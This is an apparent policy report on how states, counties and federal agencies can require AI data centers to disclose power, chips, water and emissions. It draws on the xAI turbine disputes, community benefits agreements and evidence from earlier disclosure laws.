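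A noise limit at the property line regulates land use, while a rule requiring an AI developer to test its model for dangerous abilities regulates AI. A rule requiring a chip count could do either, depending on who has to file the count and why.

The White House mentioned "AI compute", which plainly includes chips, in its December order. But its March framework protects only laws that determine the *placement* of AI infrastructure, and a requirement to count chips doesn't determine placement. A state relying on the framework would have to tie the count to a siting decision, for example by requiring it in a rezoning application.

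The FRONTIER Act raises a different problem because one company, such as Google or xAI, can both operate a data center and develop AI. A rule for every large data center, regardless of what its computers do, would have a good claim to be generally applicable. But if the rule covered only sites that train advanced models, and its preamble mentioned the dangers of AI, a court could well treat it as a risk transparency duty for AI developers.

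| Rule | Likely side | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports IT power in a zoning application | Land use | Officials need it to assess heat and electrical load |
| Operator reports chips by model, to check heat and load | Probably land use | It describes equipment on the site, though megawatts would do |
| AI developer reports its chips to a state AI office | AI regulation | The duty follows the company, not the building |
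| Operator reports which models its tenants train | AI regulation | The answer has almost no bearing on local effects |

A rule that asks for a figure in megawatts is therefore the safest from federal preemption, and it also fits zoning best. A state that openly asks for chip counts to monitor AI invites a preemption claim once Congress acts. If it calls the rule a land-use measure instead, it has to rely on the weak link between chip models and local effects.

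Companies may also challenge state data center laws under older federal statutes. Mondaq lists the Federal Power Act, which gives federal regulators control of wholesale electricity sales, among the likely grounds. That claim would be much stronger against a special electricity rate than against a requirement to report a number.

### Data centers on federal land

A developer can avoid local zoning entirely by building on federal land. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and local governments generally can't regulate the federal government's own activities without its consent. On some older military bases, the state has also given up most of its jurisdiction.

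Private companies that lease federal land have less protection from state and local rules. In California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest, but the Court assumed that the state couldn't impose its land-use plan there. By that reasoning, a disclosure requirement in a conditional use permit would probably not bind a data center on federal land, while a statewide environmental reporting law might.

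The July 2025 order directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites for data centers and the military to lease land on its bases. In what the law firm Pillsbury calls a parallel announcement, the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force invited bids to build data centers on parts of five bases, including Edwards in California and Davis-Monthan in Tucson.

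At Davis-Monthan, Tucson's new zoning rules for large data centers would probably not apply, but the city's water ordinance might if the developer wanted city water. At Edwards, a private operator might have to report to the state under AB 1577, unless it could claim the exemption for national security facilities.

Other records would come from federal agencies. A lease can require an environmental review, and anyone can request the lease under the Freedom of Information Act, although that law protects confidential business information. Private operators on federal land normally need air permits too, so outsiders could still use those permits to count the generators.

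### A federal survey of data centers

The federal government may soon collect some of this information itself. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, is testing a survey of data centers. EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies in March 2026, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. The topics include energy sources, electricity consumption, the site and its servers.

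Answering is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline. The pilots can show which questions work, but they can't produce a reliable national total, let alone a list of sites.

A mandatory survey is supposed to follow. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pressed for an annual one, and EIA told them in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) notes that it would be the first of its kind nationally.

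EIA has reason to be careful about procedure. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency process that skipped the usual public comment. Miners sued in Texas, a judge temporarily blocked the survey, and EIA agreed to end it and destroy the answers it had received. The Clean Cloud Act, a bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, would give EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency explicit authority to collect information on data centers' yearly electricity use.

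How much residents learn will depend on what EIA publishes. In its existing surveys, EIA publishes the name, owner, location and generating capacity of each power plant above 1 megawatt that connects to the grid. For commercial buildings, it publishes only statistics and keeps individual answers confidential. If EIA published the same details for data centers as it does for power plants, with IT power in place of generating capacity, the result would be better than anything California now promises. Publishing only statistics, as it does for commercial buildings, would give the public little more than California's totals.

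Even a confidential survey could help cities and counties. It would give them a tested definition of IT power, which AB 1577 lacks, and weaken the complaint that every county asks for something different. A survey doesn't normally preempt local rules that require the same information. Since confidentiality rules for federal surveys mainly bind the agency that collects the answers, a city with the power to request a site's energy data could probably ask the operator for a copy of the completed form.

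## Who checks the disclosures, and what happens when a company breaks the rules?

Permit applications, state filings and federal surveys all depend on operators to respond, and to do so truthfully. xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, show what can happen when an operator doesn't apply for a permit first. The dispute is about gas turbines, which should be easier to regulate than chips because they stand outdoors and air pollution law is decades old.

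### Memphis: 35 turbines, 15 permits

xAI opened the first Colossus site in 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. Turbines of that size normally need an air permit. The county health department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, took the view that portable turbines were exempt if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days.

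Without a permit application, the public had no official count of the turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed the site from the air and found 35. The mayor said only 15 were running. The center then released thermal images showing that at least 33 were hot. In July 2025 the health department issued a permit for 15. The local Air Pollution Control Board upheld that permit in December, as reported in Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025).

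### Southaven: a power plant across the state line

The second site, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, so it has a different regulator. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI that its turbines there would not need permits. MDEQ considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

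Federal rules soon made that position harder to defend. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued new standards for gas turbines, which set looser emission limits for temporary turbines but did not exempt turbines on trailers as mobile engines.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice in February that it would sue. In March the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the plant. xAI said the decision would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation", Mississippi Free Press reported. The vote was unanimous, although no local resident spoke in favor at the meeting, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The NAACP appealed, arguing that MDEQ should have required xAI to pay for emission cuts elsewhere because the area already fails federal smog standards.

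That permit didn't cover the temporary turbines, and xAI kept adding them. The NAACP counted at least 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, when it sued in April, and there were 69 by August.

On July 30 MDEQ and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech signed an order agreeing that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's permitting requirements. The order set a shutdown date for each turbine, but News From The States reported that it let 13 of them run past the exemption's 12-month limit. *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that xAI also agreed to monitor emissions. The company told the Memphis Flyer that all the temporary turbines would be gone by July 2027, when the permitted plant would replace them. Environmental groups said the order allowed another year of illegal pollution.

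An appendix to the order lists each turbine's type, capacity, emission controls, arrival date and retirement date. A permit application would have given residents this information a year earlier.

In June the U.S. Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the judge to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, finding that no reading of the Clean Air Act lets the government end a citizens' lawsuit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP in the case.

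On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal, which argued that the company had relied on MDEQ's exemption. The judge accepted that MDEQ had told xAI its position, but held that this position didn't bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). MDEQ replied that it wasn't a party to the case, so the ruling didn't bind the agency either. Neither ruling orders xAI to turn off a turbine or pay a penalty. Less than two weeks later, the state board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

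MDEQ knew about the turbines from the start and had approved of them, so better information alone would not have made it act. The case is in court because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. A local disclosure ordinance usually doesn't give residents a right to sue unless its drafters add one.

### Measuring the exhaust from space

In August 2026, scientists at MIT and the nonprofit Carbon Mapper published an independent check on the Southaven plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States every hour from a fixed position above the equator. TEMPO measures nitrogen dioxide in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. Nitrogen dioxide is one of the two gases together called nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form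 smog.

The researchers first compared nitrogen dioxide levels in April through July 2025, before the plant started, with levels in the same months of 2026. The average within 10 kilometers had risen by 50 percent. An older power plant nearby emitted too little to explain the increase, and the wind had weakened only slightly.

To estimate the plant's emissions, they combined the hourly scans from each two-week period. They rotated the scans so that the wind always blew in the same direction, which lined up the plumes, and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. Then they applied a calculation that amounts to this:

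NOx per hour = nitrogen dioxide in a slice across the plume × wind speed × 1.38 × 1.78

The factor of 1.38 adds the other nitrogen oxide, which TEMPO doesn't measure. The factor of 1.78 is a correction, because the method's results were too low by that factor on average when the researchers tested it on seven power plants with smokestack monitors.

They first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026, the plant emitted an estimated average of 870 kilograms of NOx an hour, with a standard error of 165. That is roughly 19 times the total of about 47 kilograms an hour that the permit allows for the 41 permanent turbines, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 26 times. Without the correction factor of 1.78, the estimate would be 489 kilograms an hour, about ten times the limit.

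That permit applies to a different set of turbines, so this doesn't show that xAI broke it. All 41 permanent turbines must have catalysts that remove most of the NOx from their exhaust, while only 14 of the 69 temporary ones had them in late July. The comparison shows how much more the temporary plant polluted than the plant regulators had reviewed.

The 870-kilogram figure may be somewhat high. Over a full year it would come to about 8,400 US tons, while Earthjustice, which has no reason to understate the problem, says the plant can emit more than 5,000. The bottom of the study's 95 percent range would also be about 5,000 tons a year. Both 5,000 and 8,400 tons are far above the permitted level.

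TEMPO can catch a large polluter that has filed nothing and show when it started. It can't confirm that the permanent plant complies, because emissions at the permitted level would be undetectable, according to Gauld and colleagues. It is also a poor measure of electricity use. If xAI fitted catalysts to every turbine, the plume could nearly vanish while the computers drew as much power as before. A data center that runs on grid power has no such plume to measure, and no emissions reading can identify a chip or a tenant.

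### Fines and other penalties

MDEQ has been stricter with xAI about construction. Mississippi requires building sites to have a permit that limits polluted runoff. At a meeting in July 2026, the agency learned that MZX Tech had already started work on about 30 acres for which it was still seeking permits. Inspectors visited the next day and found no protection around storm drains at the site of MACROHARDRR, a planned $20 billion data center. Work there seemed to have begun around the start of the year, and the last permit had expired in 2023. MDEQ warned of the maximum penalty, $25,000 for each day of unpermitted work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company told investors that the total penalty could reach $6.1 million.

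Local fines can be much smaller. Benton County, Arkansas, fines violators of its data center ordinance $1,000, an amount that AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* calls insufficient for a billion-dollar company. The table compares these amounts with the cost of a site like MACROHARDRR.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Benton County, one violation | $1,000 | 0.000005% |
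| Mississippi runoff rules, one day | $25,000 | 0.0001% |
| Possible total for xAI's Mississippi construction | $6.1 million | 0.03% |
| Most the NAACP seeks for one air violation lasting a year | $45.4 million | 0.2% |

Opening early matters more to a company than the construction cost. Suppose $15 billion of the $20 billion buys equipment that lasts five years. Each idle day then wastes about $8 million, more than the maximum total penalty for the construction work. A company that expected to wait three months for a permit would save money by starting without one and paying the fine.

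The Clean Air Act claim could be more expensive, because the maximum penalty of $124,426 a day applies to each violation. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum penalty would be about $1.2 billion. Courts can impose much less, though, and they consider whether a company tried in good faith to comply. MDEQ's exemption could help xAI most on that question.

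A city or county can't write penalties like that into a zoning code. State law often caps local fines, and the AI Now Institute's *Post-Approval Transparency Measures* notes that cities may have to amend their codes to raise them. Local officials have more influence when the company needs something from them.

Withholding a certificate of occupancy is the clearest example. If the company hasn't filed a report that its permit or an ordinance requires, the building stays closed until it does, which costs the company perhaps millions of dollars a day. The threat works only until the building opens, but it can be used again for each building on an eight-building campus, because each needs its own certificate.

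Once a data center has opened, tax breaks are probably the best tool for enforcing disclosure. If a county waives half of a 1.5 percent property tax on $4 billion of equipment, the company saves $30 million a year. The tax agreement could cancel the waiver for any year in which the company fails to report or files a false figure. This penalty grows with the size of the project, and the county can impose it without closing the data center. It doesn't work on a company that never asked for a tax break.

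Revoking the operating permit would hurt the company most, but officials are unlikely to do it over a late form. They would lose tax revenue, and a judge might find the penalty out of proportion. A permit that provides for a warning, then daily fines, then a freeze on expansion gives officials steps they would be willing to take.

### Accurate answers that go out of date

A company can also mislead the public without lying. AI companies replace their chips every few years, and the building often looks the same afterward. If an operator replaced the older chips in the earlier comparison with the newer ones and kept total power the same, it would report 42 percent fewer chips even though its computing capacity had risen by almost half. If companies had to report only the number of chips and not the model, a growing site would appear to shrink. Requiring yearly reports by model would fix most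 of this, and requiring an update within 30 days of any large change would fix more.

Reporting thresholds give companies a reason to divide projects. Under a 10-megawatt threshold, a developer could put up four 9-megawatt buildings, each owned by a separate company, and report none of them. The usual remedy is to count buildings that share an owner, operator or substation as one project.

Colossus 2 is harder to cover with such a rule because the computers are in one state and the power plant is in another, under a subsidiary's name. If a form asked only about on-site generation, xAI could truthfully leave out the Southaven turbines. The form should ask about any generation that mainly serves the data center, wherever it is.

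Tenant lists have a similar weakness. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Palantir, a software company that buys computing from Amazon. If Amazon listed every developer, operator and financier of a data center, the list wouldn't include Palantir. An operator may also not know the real identity of a tenant that signed through a shell company. Officials can compare the list with leases and tax rolls, since whoever owns the servers normally owes tax on them. Neither the leases nor the tax rolls will identify customers who rent computing by the hour.

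The most easily avoided problem is that nobody compares the forecasts in an application with what happens later. If a developer predicted 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and the meter shows 1.2 billion, anyone with both numbers can see the difference, but the numbers often go to different offices. Under California's AB 1577, the forecast goes to the city or county and the actual use goes to the Energy Commission, which publishes only totals. A local ordinance could require the operator to send both numbers to the same planner every year and explain any difference above, say, 20 percent.

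### What a county inspector could check

A county that did collect chip counts could start by checking them against electricity use. The equipment that supplies backup power to the servers usually measures their load, and an electrical inspector would know how to read it. By the earlier arithmetic, 50,000 of the newer chips need about 104 megawatts of IT power. If the servers ever drew 130 megawatts, the operator would probably have more chips than it reported, or different ones. A low reading is less informative, because chips can sit idle.

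Counting is the next step, and it is less work than it sounds. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 chips in a cabinet, or rack, so 50,000 chips fill about 694 racks. An inspector could count those in an afternoon, then choose 30 at random and compare their labels and serial numbers with the filing and the purchase invoices. If the operator had misreported a tenth of the racks, the chance of finding at least one would be:

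1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

If it had misreported only 2 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. A sample of this size would therefore catch a large false statement but could easily miss a small one, which is accurate enough because the county plans to round the figure.

Labels also have limits, because an inspector can't see the chip inside a sealed server, and operators will object to opening one that is running a customer's job. Software can list every chip in a building, but the operator controls it. Invoices from the manufacturer are harder to fake, since a second company holds a copy. The inspector also needs consent or a warrant to enter, as with any business, and can check only sites the county already knows about.

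Few counties have anyone who has checked disclosures about AI hardware. Under building codes, an owner pays an independent specialist, approved by the building official, to check items such as structural welds. Counties could use a similar method for the disclosures, but they should choose the specialist themselves, because one chosen by the operator would have a reason to overlook problems.

It should also set the dates of the visits in advance. MDEQ has its own inspectors, and the Southaven site is one of the most closely watched in the country, yet the agency learned of the 30 acres of construction there about half a year after work began. A county planning office is much less likely to notice new chips inside a finished building unless a visit is already scheduled.

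## Do local measures change what is built and how it runs?

Inspections and filings are worth paying for only if they change what somebody does. Local measures could stop a project, move it to another site, change its design, or change how the operator runs it and reports on it. There is plenty of data on stopped projects but much less evidence on the other effects, and most of that evidence comes from single cases and untested contracts.

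### Counting the projects that opposition stopped

Three companies publish the main counts, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Data Center Watch, an initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks projects that local opposition blocks or delays, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) offers the project-level data for sale. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its figures for the following quarter. The energy news site Heatmap also sells its data, and its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition.

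*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counts projects that stopped because of community opposition. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), published under the company's old name, examined 46 AI projects and urged developers to engage with residents earlier. The company advises developers, so it could profit if they took that advice.

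| Source of the count | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Not given | At least $260 billion | Canceled |
| Relae, in Johnson | July–September 2026 | 16 | Not given | Stopped |
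| Gutierrez | January 2024–May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | AI projects canceled, withdrawn or stalled |

Estimates of the value of canceled projects differ widely even for the same period. For the third quarter of 2026, Heatmap puts it at about $130 billion, while *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion, apparently from Relae's count. One reason for such gaps is that, by Heatmap's estimate, only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

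Counting delayed projects along with blocked ones makes the total much larger. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. A project that starts six months late still gets built, and one that stays unresolved for half a year could appear in two quarterly totals.

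Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap found 6 cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Gutierrez gives the same two numbers and adds more than 20 for early 2026, for a total of more than 51. The study's own dataset has only 46 projects, so the yearly numbers probably came from Heatmap and the match isn't independent confirmation.

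### What the counts can't show about cause

Heatmap says that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled, but residents may be more likely to fight proposals that were already weak. Gutierrez included a project only if documents showed that opposition was a main cause of its failure, but had no comparison group of similar unopposed projects and made no causal claims.

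The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers planned for 2026 to open late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside community opposition. Sightline's database listed only nine canceled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction, accepts that some projects are late but disputes broad claims about delays because it found others on schedule.

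A developer's stated reason may not show whether local rules changed a project. Fortune (2026) reported that one developer in Wake County, North Carolina, cited zoning changes, but that residents' protests had come first. The protests may have caused the zoning changes, or the developer may have preferred to blame the rules.

Speculative applications inflate the totals further. Suppose a company wants one $10 billion campus, applies in three counties and builds in the one that approves it. If residents objected in the other two, a tracker could record $20 billion of canceled investment, although the company built everything it planned. Duplicate requests like these were one reason for Texas's SB 6.

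Heatmap compares its $260 billion in canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to invest in 2026. The ratio, about a third, may overstate the share of investment lost, because the $800 billion is one year's spending and a canceled campus might have taken many years to build.

### Moratoriums and ballot measures

A moratorium stops projects more directly, at least for a while. More than 500 local governments have passed ordinances or moratoriums on data centers, according to a Heatmap count cited in *6 Policy Levers Local Governments Can Use* (Shaver, 2026). That count combines bans with ordinary zoning rules. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) classified 42 local actions and found 14 moratoriums and 23 zoning ordinances. Officials gave almost the same reason each time: the zoning code didn't mention data centers, and they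 needed time to study the effects and write standards.

Seattle's moratorium runs through June 2027, and Minneapolis adopted a six-month pause that exempts downtown. New York's one-year pause was the first by a state. By July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), legislators in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction; six of the bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

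On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Harwood residents reportedly had only six weeks' notice of Applied Digital's project, so a developer can disclose a project late and still win the vote.

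Forty out of 41 is a striking result, but it is weaker evidence about towns that held no vote, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are organized. It is also too early to know what effect the measures will have. They restrict construction in different ways, and voters were mainly concerned about electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

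Voters approved very different measures in two earlier votes. In June 2026, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent approved a rule requiring the city to ask voters before offering a data center developer a tax incentive. The Wisconsin rule could lead to more disclosure than the ban, because a developer that wants the incentive has to explain its project to the whole city.

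### When the missing name is the problem

Secrecy can turn officials against a project. In August 2025 the developer Tract withdrew its plan for a data center campus on about 400 acres in Mooresville, North Carolina. Town officials had made clear that they wouldn't support it, partly because nobody would tell them which company would use the site. Tract prepares land and power for data centers and finds the users later, so it may not have known. Residents also objected to the campus's size and its demand for power and water, so naming a well-known company might not have won approval.

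In Coachella, California, plans for a new electrical utility collapsed after officials and residents realized that it was meant for a potential data center, according to Western City's *Cities are caught in the middle of a data center backlash*. The information mattered because it came out while the city could still reject the project.

Two studies suggest that complaints about secrecy are common. Gutierrez collected nearly 500 documents on seven failed projects and used a language model to help sort the arguments in them. Hidden end users, nondisclosure agreements and closed-door negotiations came up more consistently than any other concern. Gutierrez chose the projects to show a range of disputes, so they may not be typical.

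Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, analyzed 798 Reddit posts and about 102,000 comments. Contested siting and secrecy accounted for 34 percent of opposition arguments, compared with 43 percent for water, power and other resources. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. Part of that margin comes from the labeling rules, which counted news of a rejected data center and any concern about electricity or water as opposition. Reddit users also may not live near the projects they discuss.

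Earlier disclosure could therefore weaken or strengthen opposition, because it would remove one of the opponents' best arguments but also give them more time to organize. Some local officials told FAS that complaints about particular problems had given way to blanket opposition over the previous six to twelve months. Where that has happened, a developer gains little from naming its tenant.

### Where the projects go instead

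None of these counts tracks whether a canceled project moved to another site, so the best evidence on relocation is indirect. The real estate firm CBRE estimates that capacity under construction in the main North American markets rose 24.8 percent over the year to a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, as reported in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). This growth suggests that local opposition is not shrinking the industry, though construction might have grown even faster without it. Customers had already leased 80 percent of the capacity being built, and only 1.4 percent of existing capacity was vacant, so a company that lost a site had a strong reason to look for another.

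Data centers may also relocate to places with less power to resist them. Gutierrez found that communities that stopped projects were slightly whiter than the national median and had modestly higher incomes, while poorer communities with more residents of color were almost absent from the group. This doesn't show that the canceled projects moved to poorer places. The study didn't look at projects that succeeded, so the pattern could also reflect where developers propose data centers.

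A local refusal may not keep a project out. Fortune (2026) reported that the town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center. The developer sued, local officials settled, and construction began weeks after the vote.

### Project Blue changes its cooling

Project Blue, the data center that prompted Tucson's new rules on nondisclosure agreements, kept its site but switched to air cooling after the city council voted 7–0 against annexing the land in August 2025. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, had wanted the city to annex the site and supply water for cooling, most of it recycled. The site is outside the city limits and stayed under the jurisdiction of Pima County, which had agreed to sell and rezone the land before the vote.

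An agreement with Pima County, evidently for this project, requires air cooling and allows water only for domestic purposes, according to FAS. The site should therefore use about as much water as any other commercial building of its size. This is unusually good evidence that a local decision changed a design, because the original plan depended on city water and the developer dropped that plan after losing access to the water.

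The change in water use is large. Removing 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 340 million gallons of water a year, by the same calculation as for Google's water in The Dalles.

Air cooling avoids nearly all of this water use but usually needs more electricity, especially in a desert summer. If it raised power usage effectiveness from 1.2 to 1.3, a site whose computers drew 100 megawatts would need another 10 megawatts, or about 88 million kilowatt-hours a year. The electric company may therefore have to generate more power because the city protected its water.

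The switch did little to make the project more transparent. The agreement requires a yearly certificate that the developer is meeting its renewable energy commitment, which it can do by buying credits, but it doesn't require a yearly report of the site's electricity use. The stricter disclosure rules that Tucson adopted after the dispute apply to projects that need the city's approval or water, and Project Blue no longer needs either.

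### Noise and water limits in other agreements

Other agreements limit noise and water use, but their effect on design is harder to show. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers of two campuses agreed to use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. Evaporating that much water would remove only about 2 megawatts of heat, so the limit effectively rules out evaporative cooling at a large site. But the developers may have planned to use closed-loop cooling anyway, which recirculates the same water and which many operators were already promoting. If the city supplies the water, it can check compliance on its own meter.

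In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, where the zoning would have allowed 70. Noise at the lower limit has about a thirtieth of the sound energy and sounds roughly a third as loud. The developer also agreed to reduce its maximum use of drinking water from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day once a reclaimed wastewater system is ready. That system could supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day for cooling, so the agreement changes the source of the water more than the amount.

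Little is known about whether operators keep such promises. FAS compared what the agreements say, not how the sites perform. Noise in Chandler, Arizona, is a rare case in which events after a site opened are documented. *Why Everything Is Getting Louder* (Bianca Bosker, 2019) describes how neighbors spent years documenting a hum from a CyrusOne data center, and how the company eventually wrapped its chillers in sound-damping covers. In 2022 the city adopted an ordinance that requires sound studies before construction and after opening. The company acted on a problem that residents could hear for themselves, but residents can't observe a site's electricity use or chips that way.

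### Ten agreements, two electricity reports

Community benefits agreements could also change how operators report. The Federation of American Scientists looked for signed ones in 2026. At first it found only Lancaster's posted publicly, and it had to file records requests for some of the others, according to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. By September its collection had grown from eight agreements to ten. Most are development or tax agreements that aren't labeled as community benefits agreements, and the St. Louis terms may still be under negotiation.

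FAS found transparency terms in nine of the ten. That sounds better than it is, as the details show.

| Agreement | Regular reports from the developer | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Yearly energy use and sources | Time to fix a breach, then court |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Yearly electricity, water, waste heat and noise | Payments for missing jobs or tax revenue |
| Pima County, Arizona | Yearly renewable energy certificate | Court, with limits; only mediation on renewable energy |
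| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Yearly jobs and wages | Suspension, termination or court |
| El Paso, Texas | Completion and employment reports | Termination or smaller tax breaks |
| Marysville, Ohio | Updates to a tax review council | Loss of tax exemptions, some repayment |
| Festus, Missouri | None on operations | Mediation, then court |
| DeKalb, Illinois | None listed | Damages or a court order to perform |
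| Frederick County, Maryland | None on operations | Arbitration, then damages |
| Warrenton, Missouri | None listed | Extra payments if jobs fall short |

Only two of the ten clearly require a yearly figure for energy use, and only St. Louis also requires one for water. Some of the "transparency" terms protect secrecy. In DeKalb, the city must treat building plans as confidential and let the company review and redact documents before the city answers a records request.

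Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) explains that the agreements are enforceable contracts. In practice, though, the remedies suit economic commitments better than reporting requirements. If El Paso's developer creates too few jobs, the city can reduce the developer's tax break. But if an operator files its energy report late and the agreement sets no penalty, the city would have to prove in court that the delay caused a loss, which would be difficult. Pima County's agreement also rules out a court order forcing the developer to meet its obligations.

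Even Lancaster's detailed agreement has gaps. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* promises noise tests before and after the sites open. FAS found that the contract mentions testing only in response to a complaint from the city, which the city can make only once every two years.

Some agreements also limit what a city can ask for later. In DeKalb, ordinances that the city adopts after approving the project apply to the developer only if it accepts them. If the city passed a general reporting rule next year, its largest data center wouldn't have to comply. A county that signs an early agreement in exchange for a one-time payment should at least keep the right to apply future disclosure rules.

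AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* prefers legislation to such agreements because each contract covers only one project. That objection is strongest for reporting, since sites can't be compared if each contract uses different categories. Water utilities and environmental advocates told FAS that they most wanted standard figures for each facility, so they could check actual use against what the developer had promised.

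### Does publishing a number change behavior?

Data center reporting rules are too new for a study of their effects, but older disclosure laws offer some evidence. The best known is the Toxics Release Inventory, which has made American factories report their yearly releases of listed chemicals since 1987. The federal government publishes the figures by site and company. The law does not limit releases, yet reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

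Disclosure probably caused part of that fall. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Investors had learned something new and could act on it by selling shares.

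But other pollution rules were tightening in the same years, and companies wrote the reports themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large drops that companies reported, so a rule can improve reported numbers more than it improves companies' conduct.

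A drinking-water law provides a cleaner test. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to customers each year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 percent. Customers drank the water, and they learned from the reports about violations that the suppliers had a legal duty to fix.

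Buildings are a closer comparison. New York and other cities make owners of large buildings report their energy use every year and publish the results. Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls (2015), in *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?*, compared offices in four cities with such laws with offices elsewhere, and found that the laws cut utility spending by about 3 percent. Ting Meng, David Hsu and Albert Han (2017) estimated larger savings in New York, 6 percent after three years and 14 percent after four. Palmer and Walls thought the early savings came mostly from owners paying more attention to their energy use.

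Data center operators hardly need a law to make them measure their electricity use, since it is one of their largest running costs and they already track it closely. There is also less waste to remove. At Google's average power usage effectiveness of 1.09, everything except the computers uses about 8 percent of the electricity, so even perfect cooling couldn't deliver a 14 percent saving. The rest would have to come from more efficient chips or less computing, and a company is unlikely to turn away customers because of bad local press about its yearly total. Water and noise are better candidates, since operators can change their cooling equipment without giving up any computing.

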